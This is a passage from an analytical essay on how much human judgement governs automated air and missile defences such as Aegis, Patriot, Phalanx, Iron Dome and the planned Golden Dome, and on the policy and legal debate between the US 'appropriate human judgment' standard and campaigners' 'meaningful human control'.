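| Phalanx, automatic | Computer | Computer | Overrides it manually |
| Iron Dome, as usually described | Operator, on the computer's recommendation | Operator, perhaps with fine timing by the computer (inferred) | Withholds the command |

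#### Aegis

Aegis connects the radar, computers and missile launchers of American cruisers and destroyers. Its radar can follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). A person can't assess that many one by one, so operators manage the system partly through *doctrine statements*. The Navy training manual *Fire Control Systems* explains that these statements set the parameters for the tactical situation and define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions.

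A hypothetical doctrine statement might cover any track that comes from the north-east, flies below 100 m, exceeds 250 m/s and gives no friendly reply. If its action is "alert the operator", the computer only issues a warning, but if its action is "engage", the computer selects both the target and the time of firing. The conditions could be identical in both cases, so knowing only that a ship has "automatic doctrine" switched on isn't enough to tell how much the crew has delegated to the computer.

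People on the ship set the launch criteria. The U.S. Navy's specification for warship manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, refers to operators entering doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats. It also calls for the manuals to describe the limits of each ship's combat system in manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation. Presumably the captain or a senior officer approves any doctrine that lets the computer fire, since a mistake in it could bring down an airliner. Watts and Bode report that Aegis can operate automatically when defending against cruise missiles.

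Supervisors may not all see the same information. Prengaman (2001), in *Integrated Ship Defense*, includes a diagram of an American ship-defence network with separate workstations for a sensor supervisor and a weapons supervisor. Judging from the job titles, the first probably checks whether the tracks are sound, while the second focuses on how the ship will respond to them. If so, the weapons supervisor may be best placed to stop one of the ship's missiles but have to rely on the sensor supervisor for the reason to do so.

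The related Ship Self-Defense System displays a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons. It can also jam the threat or launch decoys. An operator might see much the same picture in both modes, even though only the recommendation calls for the operator to act. The Department of Defense Directive on autonomous weapons requires displays to distinguish the actions the operator needs to perform from those the system will perform.

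#### Patriot

Hawley explains that in semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

A 1987 U.S. Army field manual lists automatic and manual *identification* modes separately from the engagement modes. If a crew combined manual identification with automatic engagement, a person could label a track hostile and the computer would then carry out the engagement. The operator might think of the label as a description, when in practice it was the decision to kill. The manual establishes only that both settings existed, so how often crews combined them has to be inferred.

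When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. Hawley's early studies supported that caution, because the firing logic handled unusual or ambiguous aircraft tracks poorly. The Army's practice changed after it upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley judges such engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step.

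Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing. Operators have few "decision leverage points", places where they can influence the computer's logic during an engagement. A crew that wanted to choose the targets itself but let the computer time the shots would have few ways to arrange this.

In 2003, commanders in Iraq improvised a way to hold fire. They left Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. This let them check each track again before firing. It also meant that an order to get ready was in effect an order to fire, and confusion over this contributed to the destruction of a US Navy F-18. As of 2017, according to Hawley, any Patriot shot also needed authorisation from the Air Force, outside the battery, although there is often too little time to get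 permission when the target is a ballistic missile.

#### Phalanx

Phalanx, the ship-mounted gun, has the best-documented automatic sequence of the four. U.S. Navy's *Close-In Weapons Subsystem* lists automatic and manual modes against aircraft and missiles, with one control panel at the gun and another elsewhere. Watts and Bode quote a step-by-step account of the automatic mode:

1. The search radar picks up an incoming threat at about 10 miles, and the software starts a track and assigns it a priority.
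2. The software confirms the threat, and the fire-control radar locks on at about 5 miles.
3. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles, or at a range that the software chooses, and keeps firing until it has destroyed or disabled the threat.
4. The system moves on to the next threat or ceases fire.

A missile flying at 900 m/s takes about 14 seconds to cover the eight miles between where it is first detected and where the gun opens fire. The system locks on only about 5 seconds before firing. A supervisor who waits for the lock as a sign that the system will fire has those 5 seconds to recognise a mistake and override the system. If the missile is flying at 300 m/s, the supervisor has about 16 seconds.

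Timing decisions continue after the gun starts firing. In automatic mode, the system decides when to start, when to stop and which target to engage next, so approval to "engage that missile" would not describe what the operator has permitted. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British parliament, Watts describes automatic mode as needing no immediate human supervision. It has a manual override, but that doesn't establish that anyone is monitoring the system.

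Newer versions of the gun also have stations where an operator can track and identify targets visually before firing. The manufacturer, Raytheon, recommends this for helicopters and fast boats at sea, and for confirming incoming threats on land. Early models of these versions needed a person to aim the gun at small boats. Involving a person makes sense for boats because they are slower than anti-ship missiles, which leaves more time to identify them, and are far more likely to carry civilians.

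#### Iron Dome

Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets fired at towns, classifies each rocket by its predicted impact point, and the crew can ignore one heading for empty ground. This saves interceptors. It also leaves the operator with a narrower decision than a Patriot crew's, because an object on a ballistic path towards a town is unlikely to be a friendly aircraft.

Iron Dome requires a command to fire in Human Rights Watch's description, so a person judges each launch, at least in form. Public accounts do not establish whether the system also has a mode that fires without the command. There is some reason to suspect that it does, based on another Israeli system, Arrow. According to Watts and Bode, Arrow's manufacturer advertises both an automated and a "Man-in-the-Loop" mode, whereas early press reports said that officers decided when to fire. A press description of normal practice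 can be accurate and still omit a setting that crews keep for emergencies.

### Mass raids in Ukraine and the Middle East

More militaries now have weapons like these. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* puts the number at about 40, and the scale of recent attacks suggests why they want them. On one night in September 2025, Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys and 13 missiles at Ukraine, according to the Ukrainian air force. In June 2025, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and around 1,000 drones at Israel over twelve days, according to Israeli estimates.

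The drones and the ballistic missiles put different kinds of pressure on an operator. Under the figures above, a drone at 50 m/s leaves more than six minutes, enough to examine it carefully before deciding. But if 40 arrive together and the operator spends 20 seconds on each, time runs out after 19. The operator could work faster and check less, more people could share the work, or the crew could approve the whole group in one decision and let the computer time the shots. Group approval keeps a person responsible for selecting the targets, provided that all 40 tracks belong to one attack.

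Missile-defence systems do not always launch against an attack. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) recounts how an attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, in January 2024. The drone approached as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. A system with criteria loose enough to shoot at the attacker might also have shot at the friendly drone. That would have been a minor mistake, but if a crewed aircraft had been on the same path, the mistake could have killed its crew.

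Gopalaswamy and Dant also report that warships defending against drones in the Red Sea used interceptors that cost a hundred times more than their targets. Slow drones leave time for shoot-look-shoot, so routinely firing salvos at them would waste a lot of money. The defenders are mainly short of people to watch the screens. Defense One (2025) quoted an industry speaker who hoped that smarter fire control could cut a crew from a dozen to "two men in a can". The speaker called this moving the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop", but then described software that recommends intercepts, and software that only recommends still leaves the person in the loop. If the two remaining crew members can't examine every recommendation, though, "on the loop" may be the more accurate label.

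### Human control in Golden Dome

The United States plans to join many such systems in Golden Dome, a shield for its own territory that may include interceptors in orbit. General Michael Guetlein, who directs the programme, estimated in written testimony that it would cost about $185 billion through 2035 (*Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). Its funding is uncertain because the White House sought about 97% of a $17.5 billion request for 2027 through a contested budget procedure (*‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, Defense One, 2026).

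The testimony does not discuss who would decide to fire, but officials have addressed this elsewhere. In February 2026, Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* quoted a programme official who expected AI to "rapidly present options to decision-makers", which sounds like decision support. In August, Guetlein told an audience in Alabama that operators would choose the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated", and would want more of it as a fight sped up (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*). In September he said that command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as the threat accelerated.

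The peacetime commitment has some value, because a suspicious track in peacetime is most likely to be a satellite launch, a test or a piece of debris, and shooting at another country's rocket by mistake could start a war. But the commitment doesn't cover a large attack, when the system would do most of its firing. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated, which engagements the system would then take on by itself, and what would happen if an enemy learned how to change the setting. According to Guetlein's statements, a person would control the setting, much as a ship's officer does when switching Phalanx to automatic, but the consequences would be far larger.

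Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, has argued for automation using a scenario in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. SecurityWeek reported in March 2026 that he considers an automatic response low-risk because it would take place in space, against "something that's trying to get you". In Pirate Wires he added that AI might distinguish a missile from a decoy and choose which weapon to use. His argument about risk depends on correctly identifying the object as a threat, which is the hardest part because a rocket carrying astronauts also climbs into space under thrust.

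His argument about time is better. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes him telling Congress that an orbiting interceptor might hit the missile in those first 90 seconds, before it releases decoys. Suppose, with invented figures, that satellites need 20 seconds to detect the launch and form a track, and the interceptor must travel 300 km at an average of 6 km/s, which takes 50 seconds. That leaves a person 20 seconds to decide. This may be enough time to approve one shot, but it isn't enough to approve hundreds if hundreds of missiles rise at once, as Gopalaswamy and Dant also point out.

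An officer might still approve the whole attack as one group. If sensors have already found 200 rising missiles and the officer authorises interceptors against those 200, this looks like automated timing. It becomes automated selection if the permission extends to "anything else that comes from the same place", because that includes missiles nobody has seen yet. In a fast attack, officers would be under heavy pressure to give the wider permission.

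The time available for a launch decision could differ between layers of a missile shield. A statement in the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes several layers of defence, on the ground and in space, that would provide more opportunities to engage each threat. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour. The first layer might have 20 seconds for a decision, but a later one could have several minutes, long enough for a person to examine a track and for the crew to check one shot before firing the next. Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon research official, argues that the timelines require fully autonomous command and control (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*), but that claim is too broad if it covers every part of the shield.

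The government could therefore allow automatic fire in the first layer and require a human decision in later ones. Michael has said the military is working out different levels of autonomy for different levels of risk, which would fit such a plan. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), the first large tests concentrated on software and the links between sensors and weapons, so they did not have to settle which layers could fire automatically.

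## The case for supervising a system within approved limits

Many officials and defence analysts think people can exercise enough judgement over a weapon without approving each engagement, if they decide what it may attack, where and for how long, and then supervise it as far as conditions allow. The United States has set out this position in most detail, mainly at the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

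The United States told the talks in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) that the key issue was ensuring that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. By that measure, an automatic gun that reliably hits the right building is better than a manually fired one that often hits the wrong building.

The US delegation said in *Agenda item 5(a)* (September 2020) that humanitarian law does not require "human control" as such. The law requires distinction, proportionality and precautions, and in the delegation's view human control is one way of achieving them. A US submission in 2024 repeated an older American position that the law is concerned with how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do, however advanced the machine is.

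American officials also object to "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners prefer. Horowitz explains that it implies a degree of supervision that many existing guided weapons don't meet, let alone unguided ones. Nobody can control an ordinary bomb, for example, once it is falling.

### Other governments

In 2025, Israel and Russia joined the United States in opposing the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in a draft text, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a record of the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Russia complained that the term had no general relation to international law and was too subjective. The United States doubted that it was a settled concept. Opposing the phrase is only weak evidence that a government shares the whole American view, and Russia's complaint about subjectivity would apply equally to the American standard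 of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Britain, Australia and Germany all supported the phrase, but at least some of them are closer to Washington's position than this suggests. According to a 2026 comparison of official wordings on The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's Ministry of Defence requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also notes that several Western militaries have adopted flexible standards of this kind. None of these wordings plainly requires a person to approve each shot.

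The dispute is therefore partly about how firm the written standard should be. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy, reports that several states wanted binding language covering a weapon's entire life cycle. The United States preferred to keep its own flexible wording.

### Deciding before the fight

Supporters argue that most of the careful judgement should happen before the shooting starts, when there is more time for it. An officer who plans an attack hours ahead can ask for better pictures, take a lawyer's advice, estimate the harm to civilians and refer hard cases to a superior, whereas the operator in the earlier missile example had about eleven seconds.

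Military practice already works largely this way. American joint doctrine has long divided targeting into six phases, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the damage, and most of the deliberation comes before anyone launches a weapon. Horowitz defines appropriate human judgement as an informed human decision before the use of force. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* (2023) lists a duty of care for those who authorise or direct a weapon's use as well as those who operate it, so the operator is not the only person expected to exercise judgement.

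But the planner decides using older information, which matters more the faster the situation changes. A bridge, for example, will be in the same place tomorrow, though the traffic on it will be different.

Tanks are a harder case because their formation can change after a commander approves the attack. In Noah Tan's example from Just Security, the commander sends a drone swarm against tanks seen twenty minutes earlier, and the approved formation no longer exists when the swarm arrives. Tan thinks that letting the swarm search for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgement, even if the drones stay inside the area they were sent to search. If they then attacked unlawfully, it would be unclear whether, or how, the commander who approved the original target was responsible.

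The approval goes out of date quickly, as a rough calculation shows. A tank driving across country at 5 m/s can be 6 km away after twenty minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 113 km². After five minutes the circle covers only 7 km², because the area grows with the square of the delay. If there is one unrelated vehicle per 20 km² that the drones might mistake for part of the formation, the larger circle would contain five or six such vehicles and the smaller one would probably contain none.

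A supporter could point out that an enemy tank is normally a lawful target whether or not it belonged to the formation, but the commander also judged what was around the tanks. Ten tanks in an open field may endanger no civilians, but if one of them is parked against the wall of an occupied farmhouse, striking it raises a question of proportionality that nobody considered when approving the attack. So the approval can fail even when the drones identify every tank correctly.

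The better reply is to set tighter limits and require the weapon to stop or get new approval when it reaches them. The Pentagon's Directive already has a version of this rule, under which a system that can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints its users intended must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The swarm's commander could let permission lapse after eight minutes, or make it conditional on finding at least six tanks within 500 m of one another.

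Approved limits work well when the weapon can measure them. A drone can track time, and it can usually determine its position unless someone is jamming satellite navigation. Counting tanks is harder because trees and camouflage hide them. Detecting that a family has taken shelter in a farmhouse may be impossible from the air, and a weapon can't stop at a limit if it can't detect that it has crossed it.

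The drones also need a working radio link to ask again. Horowitz argues that the United States needs autonomous weapons partly because it may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Without a link, the drones could only stop, and the commander would lose the attack and perhaps the drones. Commanders who expect this often will be tempted to write looser limits. The reply therefore works only if armed forces are willing to waste many sorties.

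### Carrying out a decision already made

The best argument for automated timing is that the computer only carries out a human decision accurately. Once an officer has decided to shoot down a particular aircraft, a computer that fires at seven seconds past the minute instead of nine makes no further decision about that aircraft. This reasoning has been the basis for computed bomb release for decades.

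The argument weakens as the firing window gets longer. If an officer permits a strike on a bridge at any moment in the next six hours, the timing determines whether a bus is on the bridge when the strike hits. A person timing the strike could wait for the bus to cross, but a computer will wait only if someone thought to make an empty bridge a condition for firing.

This argument doesn't cover automated selection. The *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) drew much the same distinction between a weapon that carries out someone's intention to strike a particular target or group and one that finds and attacks targets its users didn't know about when they switched it on. In the second case, the users had made no earlier decision about that target for the machine to carry out.

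Horowitz uses a hypothetical missile to argue that autonomous weapons can resemble existing ones. A commander authorises force in an area without communications, and an operator launches the missile. It then switches on its seeker, looks for a target with image-recognition software and attacks. Nobody can override it after launch. Horowitz likens this to firing an AIM-120 radar-guided missile today, except that the hypothetical missile has a smarter seeker.

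The comparison works if the operator has a particular aircraft in mind and launches so that the seeker will find only that one, as with today's fire-and-forget missiles. A smarter seeker would make that method safer. But if the missile searches for anything that matches its software, the operator has approved a description, and the quality of the judgement depends on how well that description includes the lawful targets and excludes everything else.

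Some target descriptions distinguish military from civilian objects much better than others. Horowitz also imagines a future uncrewed aircraft with permission to attack enemy bombers on a given mission, firing as it identifies them. Few civilian aircraft look like bombers. Permission to attack maritime patrol aircraft would be riskier, because the American P-8, for example, is built on the airframe of the Boeing 737 airliner.

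Horowitz adds that the commander who authorised the mission would remain accountable for the use of force. This gives commanders a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help the drone tell a patrol aircraft from an airliner, and a commander can accept full responsibility for a decision made on poor information.

### The revised targeting doctrine of 2026

Software that can start part of the targeting process itself makes it harder to say what people decide and what machines carry out. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its "Joint Targeting" doctrine without publishing it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that a human operator initiates each action under the existing rules, while the revision could let AI start some steps under a person's supervision.

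The size of this change depends on which steps the software performs. If it notices a suspicious vehicle and points a camera at it, an officer still decides whether to attack. If it assigns a drone to strike the vehicle and gives an officer one minute to object, the officer can veto the attack but no longer has to approve it. It is unclear from Amoussou's account which of these the doctrine permits.

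A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and according to the account, military leaders keep control of each engagement. This points towards the milder reading of the doctrine, but the official was describing the tools the Pentagon uses now, and doctrine also guides what it will use later. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision took several years and drew on operational lessons and advances in AI, which suggests that its authors expect it to last for a while.

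In June 2026, David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told the military news site Task & Purpose that AI "supporting the kill chain" is different from AI "controlling" it. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. Deptula's test is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate judgement over the use of force.

Software that starts steps could fall on either side of that line. Suppose it searches pictures of 500 vehicles and opens files on 12 of them. An officer may carefully approve or reject each of the 12 and never learn why the software passed over the other 488. If all 12 are military targets, this does little harm to civilians. If the software tends to pick out delivery vans, a careful officer will reject most of them, but a tired one may not.

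### Defending against many attackers at once

When a raid brings more missiles than a crew can approve one by one, requiring approval for each shot can lead to the deaths of the people the weapon is meant to protect. Horowitz gives the example of Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun that he judges the US Navy has used safely for decades, most recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, on whether a person could be in the loop for every autonomous decision: "I don't think that's possible anymore."

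Martell's remark is persuasive for a large missile raid, but much less so for weapons in general. Even in a raid, a person can often approve many targets at once, as with the 40 drones in the earlier example, and leave only the timing to the computer. Automated selection becomes necessary when the next missile may appear too late for anyone to add it to the approved targets.

Invented figures can illustrate the strength of the case. Suppose that approving each shot lets through ten more missiles than automatic fire would, and that each missile kills five sailors on average, or 50 in total. Suppose also that the automatic mode might shoot down an airliner with 200 people on board. During the raid, automatic fire leads to fewer deaths on average unless the chance of that mistake is 25% or more, and no navy would keep a system with a risk that high.

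If the crew leaves the automatic mode on for 100 days to be ready for one such raid, automatic fire breaks even at a chance of only about 0.25% a day. The law doesn't allow an officer simply to trade passengers' lives for sailors' lives, and a real estimate would need many more terms. Still, the calculation suggests that the argument from saturation supports a mode that crews switch on for an attack and off afterwards, but is a poor reason to leave automatic selection running in a busy sky.

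The case for supervising a defensive weapon does not transfer easily to attacking weapons. A ship's crew under attack may be dead in half a minute if it holds its fire. A commander deciding whether to use a drone swarm usually has more time to think, although holding it back loses an opportunity, which can also lead to deaths.

### One standard for many weapons and settings

The United States has deliberately left "appropriate" undefined. A 2016 statement by the US mission to the UN, cited by Just Security, said that the right level of human judgement changes with the environment. It also depends on factors such as what the weapon does, how much time there is and how the weapon might fail. If a person had to approve every shot, a ship under attack could be sunk, but a rule loose enough to protect the ship would be reckless for an armed robot in a town.

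Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to use autonomous weapons without weakening accountability. Ships and aircraft are easier to recognise than individual fighters, whose status can depend on what they are doing. An autonomous tank would meet so many kinds of targets and surroundings that, with current AI, it would probably need a lot of human oversight and a narrow mission. This is a stricter limit than critics sometimes think the American position includes.

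A fixed rule might also lead to more civilian deaths. The United States (2019) argued in a working paper that existing law is a comprehensive framework for autonomy in weapons, and that new technology could reduce civilian casualties and make it easier to investigate incidents. If an automated weapon hit fewer bystanders than one under closer human control, banning it would be hard to justify on humanitarian grounds. But the United States claimed only a possible benefit, which has to be shown for each weapon in the conditions where people will use it.

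Human Rights Watch (2025) thinks the American reasoning is backwards, and would let the level of human judgement and control determine whether a setting is acceptable. To support this, its speaker recalled in a statement to the UN talks that supporters of cluster munitions used to say they would be safe against tanks in a desert. Once states had the weapons, they used them repeatedly in cities and towns.

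The history shows that an assurance about where a weapon will be used may not hold in the next war, though it doesn't prove that every flexible standard will fail in the same way. Phalanx began at sea and later moved to land bases. In that case the practice adapted sensibly, since the manufacturer recommends that a person confirm incoming threats on land. An assurance about location is weaker for a drone that can fly anywhere than for a gun fixed to a ship's deck.

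Supporters of flexibility already accept one fixed rule. Horowitz notes that the US promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on starting and ending the use of nuclear weapons, and he thinks this arguably makes sense given the weapons' destructive power. Supporters therefore can't object to fixed rules as such, and they need to explain why no other weapon or kind of target is dangerous enough to deserve one.

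A flexible standard is also easy to misread. In his commentary for CSIS, Gregory Allen quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who in 2021 was responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office. Pelini said that policy required a person to authorise the engagement. Allen writes that Pelini was "simply wrong". Pelini thus believed that he couldn't use the kind of automation for which saturation attacks are the strongest argument.

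The standard may also be weakening. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), a Pentagon memo on AI in January 2026 "apparently removed" the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate judgement. Tan's article in Just Security, written in July, still treated the requirement as current policy, though the White House had by then ordered a review of the Directive. If the requirement is dropped, commanders will still have their duties under the law of war, but the American case will lose the safeguard that US diplomats have presented to other governments for years.

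## The case for human judgement at each lethal decision

Critics of the American position want a person's judgement closer to the moment of killing, but they disagree about how close. Some ask for a human decision every time a weapon takes a life. Others ask for "meaningful human control", which may allow a machine to fire many times after one decision. Hardly any critics insist on human approval for each shot in missile defence, where people have the least time to decide.

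### Who asks for a decision every time

The strictest demand comes from Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed a treaty that would forbid taking a human life without an informed and considered human decision to do so "in each and every use of force".

On this view, the person deciding each lethal engagement needs time to deliberate, suitable training and enough information, and must answer for the result. A quick press of a button is not enough, and someone who has to confirm a stream of targets at speed may be "no better than an automaton".

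Asaro's rule probably permits automated timing over short periods. He defines an autonomous weapon as one that can start using lethal force without a person's "specific, conscious, and deliberate decision". In the earlier warship example, the officer who names aircraft A and B has made such a decision about both, and a computer that picks the moment to fire doesn't replace it. But Asaro also wants a person involved in deciding whether lethal force "will actually be used in each case". An officer who gives permission lasting six hours hasn't fully decided whether it will be.

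Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, came close to the same demand. As the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, he wrote that "a human being somewhere" has to decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. The word "somewhere" leaves open how near to the shot that person must be. Heyns asked states to suspend the testing, production and use of these weapons until they had agreed on rules, but he did not call for a ban.

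Human Rights Watch (2013) wanted a treaty to establish that only a human being may decide to use lethal force against another. Its *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) said people should control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". This is a larger unit of decision, because one attack can involve many shots.

### The history of "meaningful human control"

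The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article requiring states to review new weapons. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, a Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an uncrewed aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors as a small technical step that could be entirely legal.

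Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out the conflict. Somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so if those limits alone count as human control, the minister's promise rules out no weapon. The group asked Britain to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, and set out what that requires. The people responsible need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. An operator has to start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the outcome.

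The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" was a deliberate placeholder. Article 36 (2016) started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, isn't exercising control in any real sense. The group left states to negotiate how much more they should require.

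The vagueness probably helped the phrase spread. Human Rights Watch counted at least nine states that mentioned human control at the first UN expert meeting on these weapons in 2014, and at least 27 a year later. The Czech Republic supported the idea but called it "challenging" to establish what it would entail.

The United States and Israel preferred the phrase "appropriate human judgment". In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, Docherty (2020) objects that judgement is only a thought process. A supervisor can correctly judge that an attack is wrong and have no means of stopping it. The objection to the word is fair, but the Pentagon's Directive also requires operators of supervised weapons to be able to end an engagement.

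Weapons treaties have long restricted weapons that act without human control. Human Rights Watch cites a 1907 convention that required unanchored contact mines at sea to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off, but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote command. That soldier chooses both the victim and the moment, while someone who lays a victim-activated mine chooses neither. The treaty is therefore a good precedent against letting a machine select people as targets, but it offers little guidance on a weapon whose user chooses the target and leaves only the moment of firing to a computer.

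### What these critics would allow in missile defence

None of these critics calls for scrapping existing missile defences, though their reasons differ. Docherty thinks that Iron Dome and Phalanx "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". They work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions, and a person can override them.

Article 36 (2024) takes the same view of Iron Dome, Aegis and C-RAM, a land-based defence against rockets and mortar shells. It counts all three as autonomous weapons but would regulate them instead of banning them, because their users can understand what will trigger them and can control where and for how long they run, and because the targets are weapons, not people. The Pentagon exempts some local defences against sudden or saturation attacks from its senior-level review of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch,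 a little more reluctant than Article 36, conceded in 2023 that such an exception "may be legitimate".

The override is the weakest of these reasons. Against a missile flying at 900 m/s, Phalanx locks on only about five seconds before it fires. Heyns warned that a supervisor who can't follow the machine's decisions in time is out of the loop in practice, which makes the weapon effectively autonomous. Yet he listed Phalanx among weapons with some degree of autonomy and wrote that nobody had deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy. By his own test, Phalanx in automatic mode looks like a counterexample to that claim.

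Article 36's reasons are stronger because they don't depend on the override, but they hold only under certain conditions, such as a useful limit on how long the gun stays in automatic mode. An operator who leaves it in that mode for a week beside a busy air route hasn't set such a limit.

Asaro names anti-ballistic missile defences as a borderline case that a treaty could cover or exempt. Exempting them would fit his principle, which protects human lives, because an incoming missile has nobody aboard.

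These critics disagree more about crewed aircraft than about missiles, and Phalanx can engage both. Article 36 wants to prohibit systems that target people "directly", and compares the distinction between targeting people and targeting objects to the one between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines. By that comparison, a weapon that targets a fighter jet is targeting an object, even though it will probably kill the pilot, so states would regulate it rather than ban it. Asaro's principle does not allow this distinction, because shooting down the jet takes the pilot's life.

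### What counts as an attack

The legal argument relies on the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Article 57 of the Protocol places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The campaign group Article 36 infers that only humans can fill this role, since only humans can owe legal duties. The group therefore argues that a machine may not attack a military objective unless a person has judged an attack on that objective in the circumstances of the time. Programming the judgement into the machine beforehand would abandon the case-by-case assessment that the law requires.

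Asaro adds that applying the rules takes interpretation, unlike applying the rules of chess. Heyns makes a similar point about proportionality, which lawyers explain through notions such as "common sense", "good faith" and the "reasonable military commander".

All of this ties human judgement to *an attack*, so it matters how large a single attack can be. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in ...". This definition covers defensive fire but does not specify the size of an attack.

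A single shot is too small a unit for legal judgement. The F-15 in the American gunnery test fired 110 rounds in 1.1 seconds, and nobody would expect a pilot to make a separate legal judgement about each one.

A whole operation is too large to be covered by a single legal judgement. Suppose a general decides that the military advantage of six weeks of bombing will outweigh the expected civilian harm. If the law required no other judgement, that decision would cover an indefensible strike on a market on the ninth day. Article 36 gives this as its reason for keeping legal judgement at the tactical level.

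A raid, a convoy or a bridge is a more sensible unit. The group accepts that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, as long as it has some boundary in space, time or concept. The Protocol supports a boundary, since Article 51 forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single one. When they joined, Britain, Germany and several other states declared that they would assess the military advantage of an attack "as a whole" and not only of its isolated parts, which assumes that an attack can have parts.

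On this view, an officer who approves the interception of 40 drones in one raid has judged one attack, and a computer may time the 40 shots. Another raid from a different direction an hour later requires a new judgement. A weapon left in automatic mode would go from one attack to the next without that judgement, which Article 36 considers unlawful.

The "specific target group" in American policy is a unit of about the same size. The two sides are therefore closer on automated timing than their slogans suggest. They disagree mainly about weapons that find their own targets.

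Article 36 also worries that the definition of a single attack will expand. If a weapon can search 100 km² for a day, its users have a reason to call the whole search one attack. Lawyers reviewing the weapon would then ask whether commanders can lawfully use it in an "attack" that the weapon had helped to redefine. Article 36 admits that existing law doesn't settle how widely a group of vehicles can spread before it stops being one objective. The commander of the drone swarm in the earlier tank example faced the same gap, which weakens any claim that Article 57 already answers the question.

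### When the planner decided hours ago

Defenders of advance approval have a strong reply to the legal argument. Article 57 covers those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, and planners routinely approve strikes hours before anyone fires. If a cruise missile can lawfully hit a bunker three hours after the last human decision, the law can't require a human decision at the moment of firing.

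This shows that a rule based only on elapsed time fails. But an old approval may not be good enough, because proportionality depends on the facts at the time, and some facts stay true much longer than others.

A simple model shows how much longer. Suppose that changes important enough to alter the decision, such as a launcher driving away or a family arriving, happen at random, on average once in every period τ. The chance of at least one such change during a delay *t* is then:

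chance of a change = 1 − e^(−*t*/τ)

With invented values of τ, the results look like this:

| Target | Average time between important changes | After 30 seconds | After 10 minutes | After 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buried bunker | 30 days | under 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| Parked missile launcher | 2 hours | 0.4% | 8% | 95% |
| Fighter in a busy street | 2 minutes | 22% | 99% | almost 100% |

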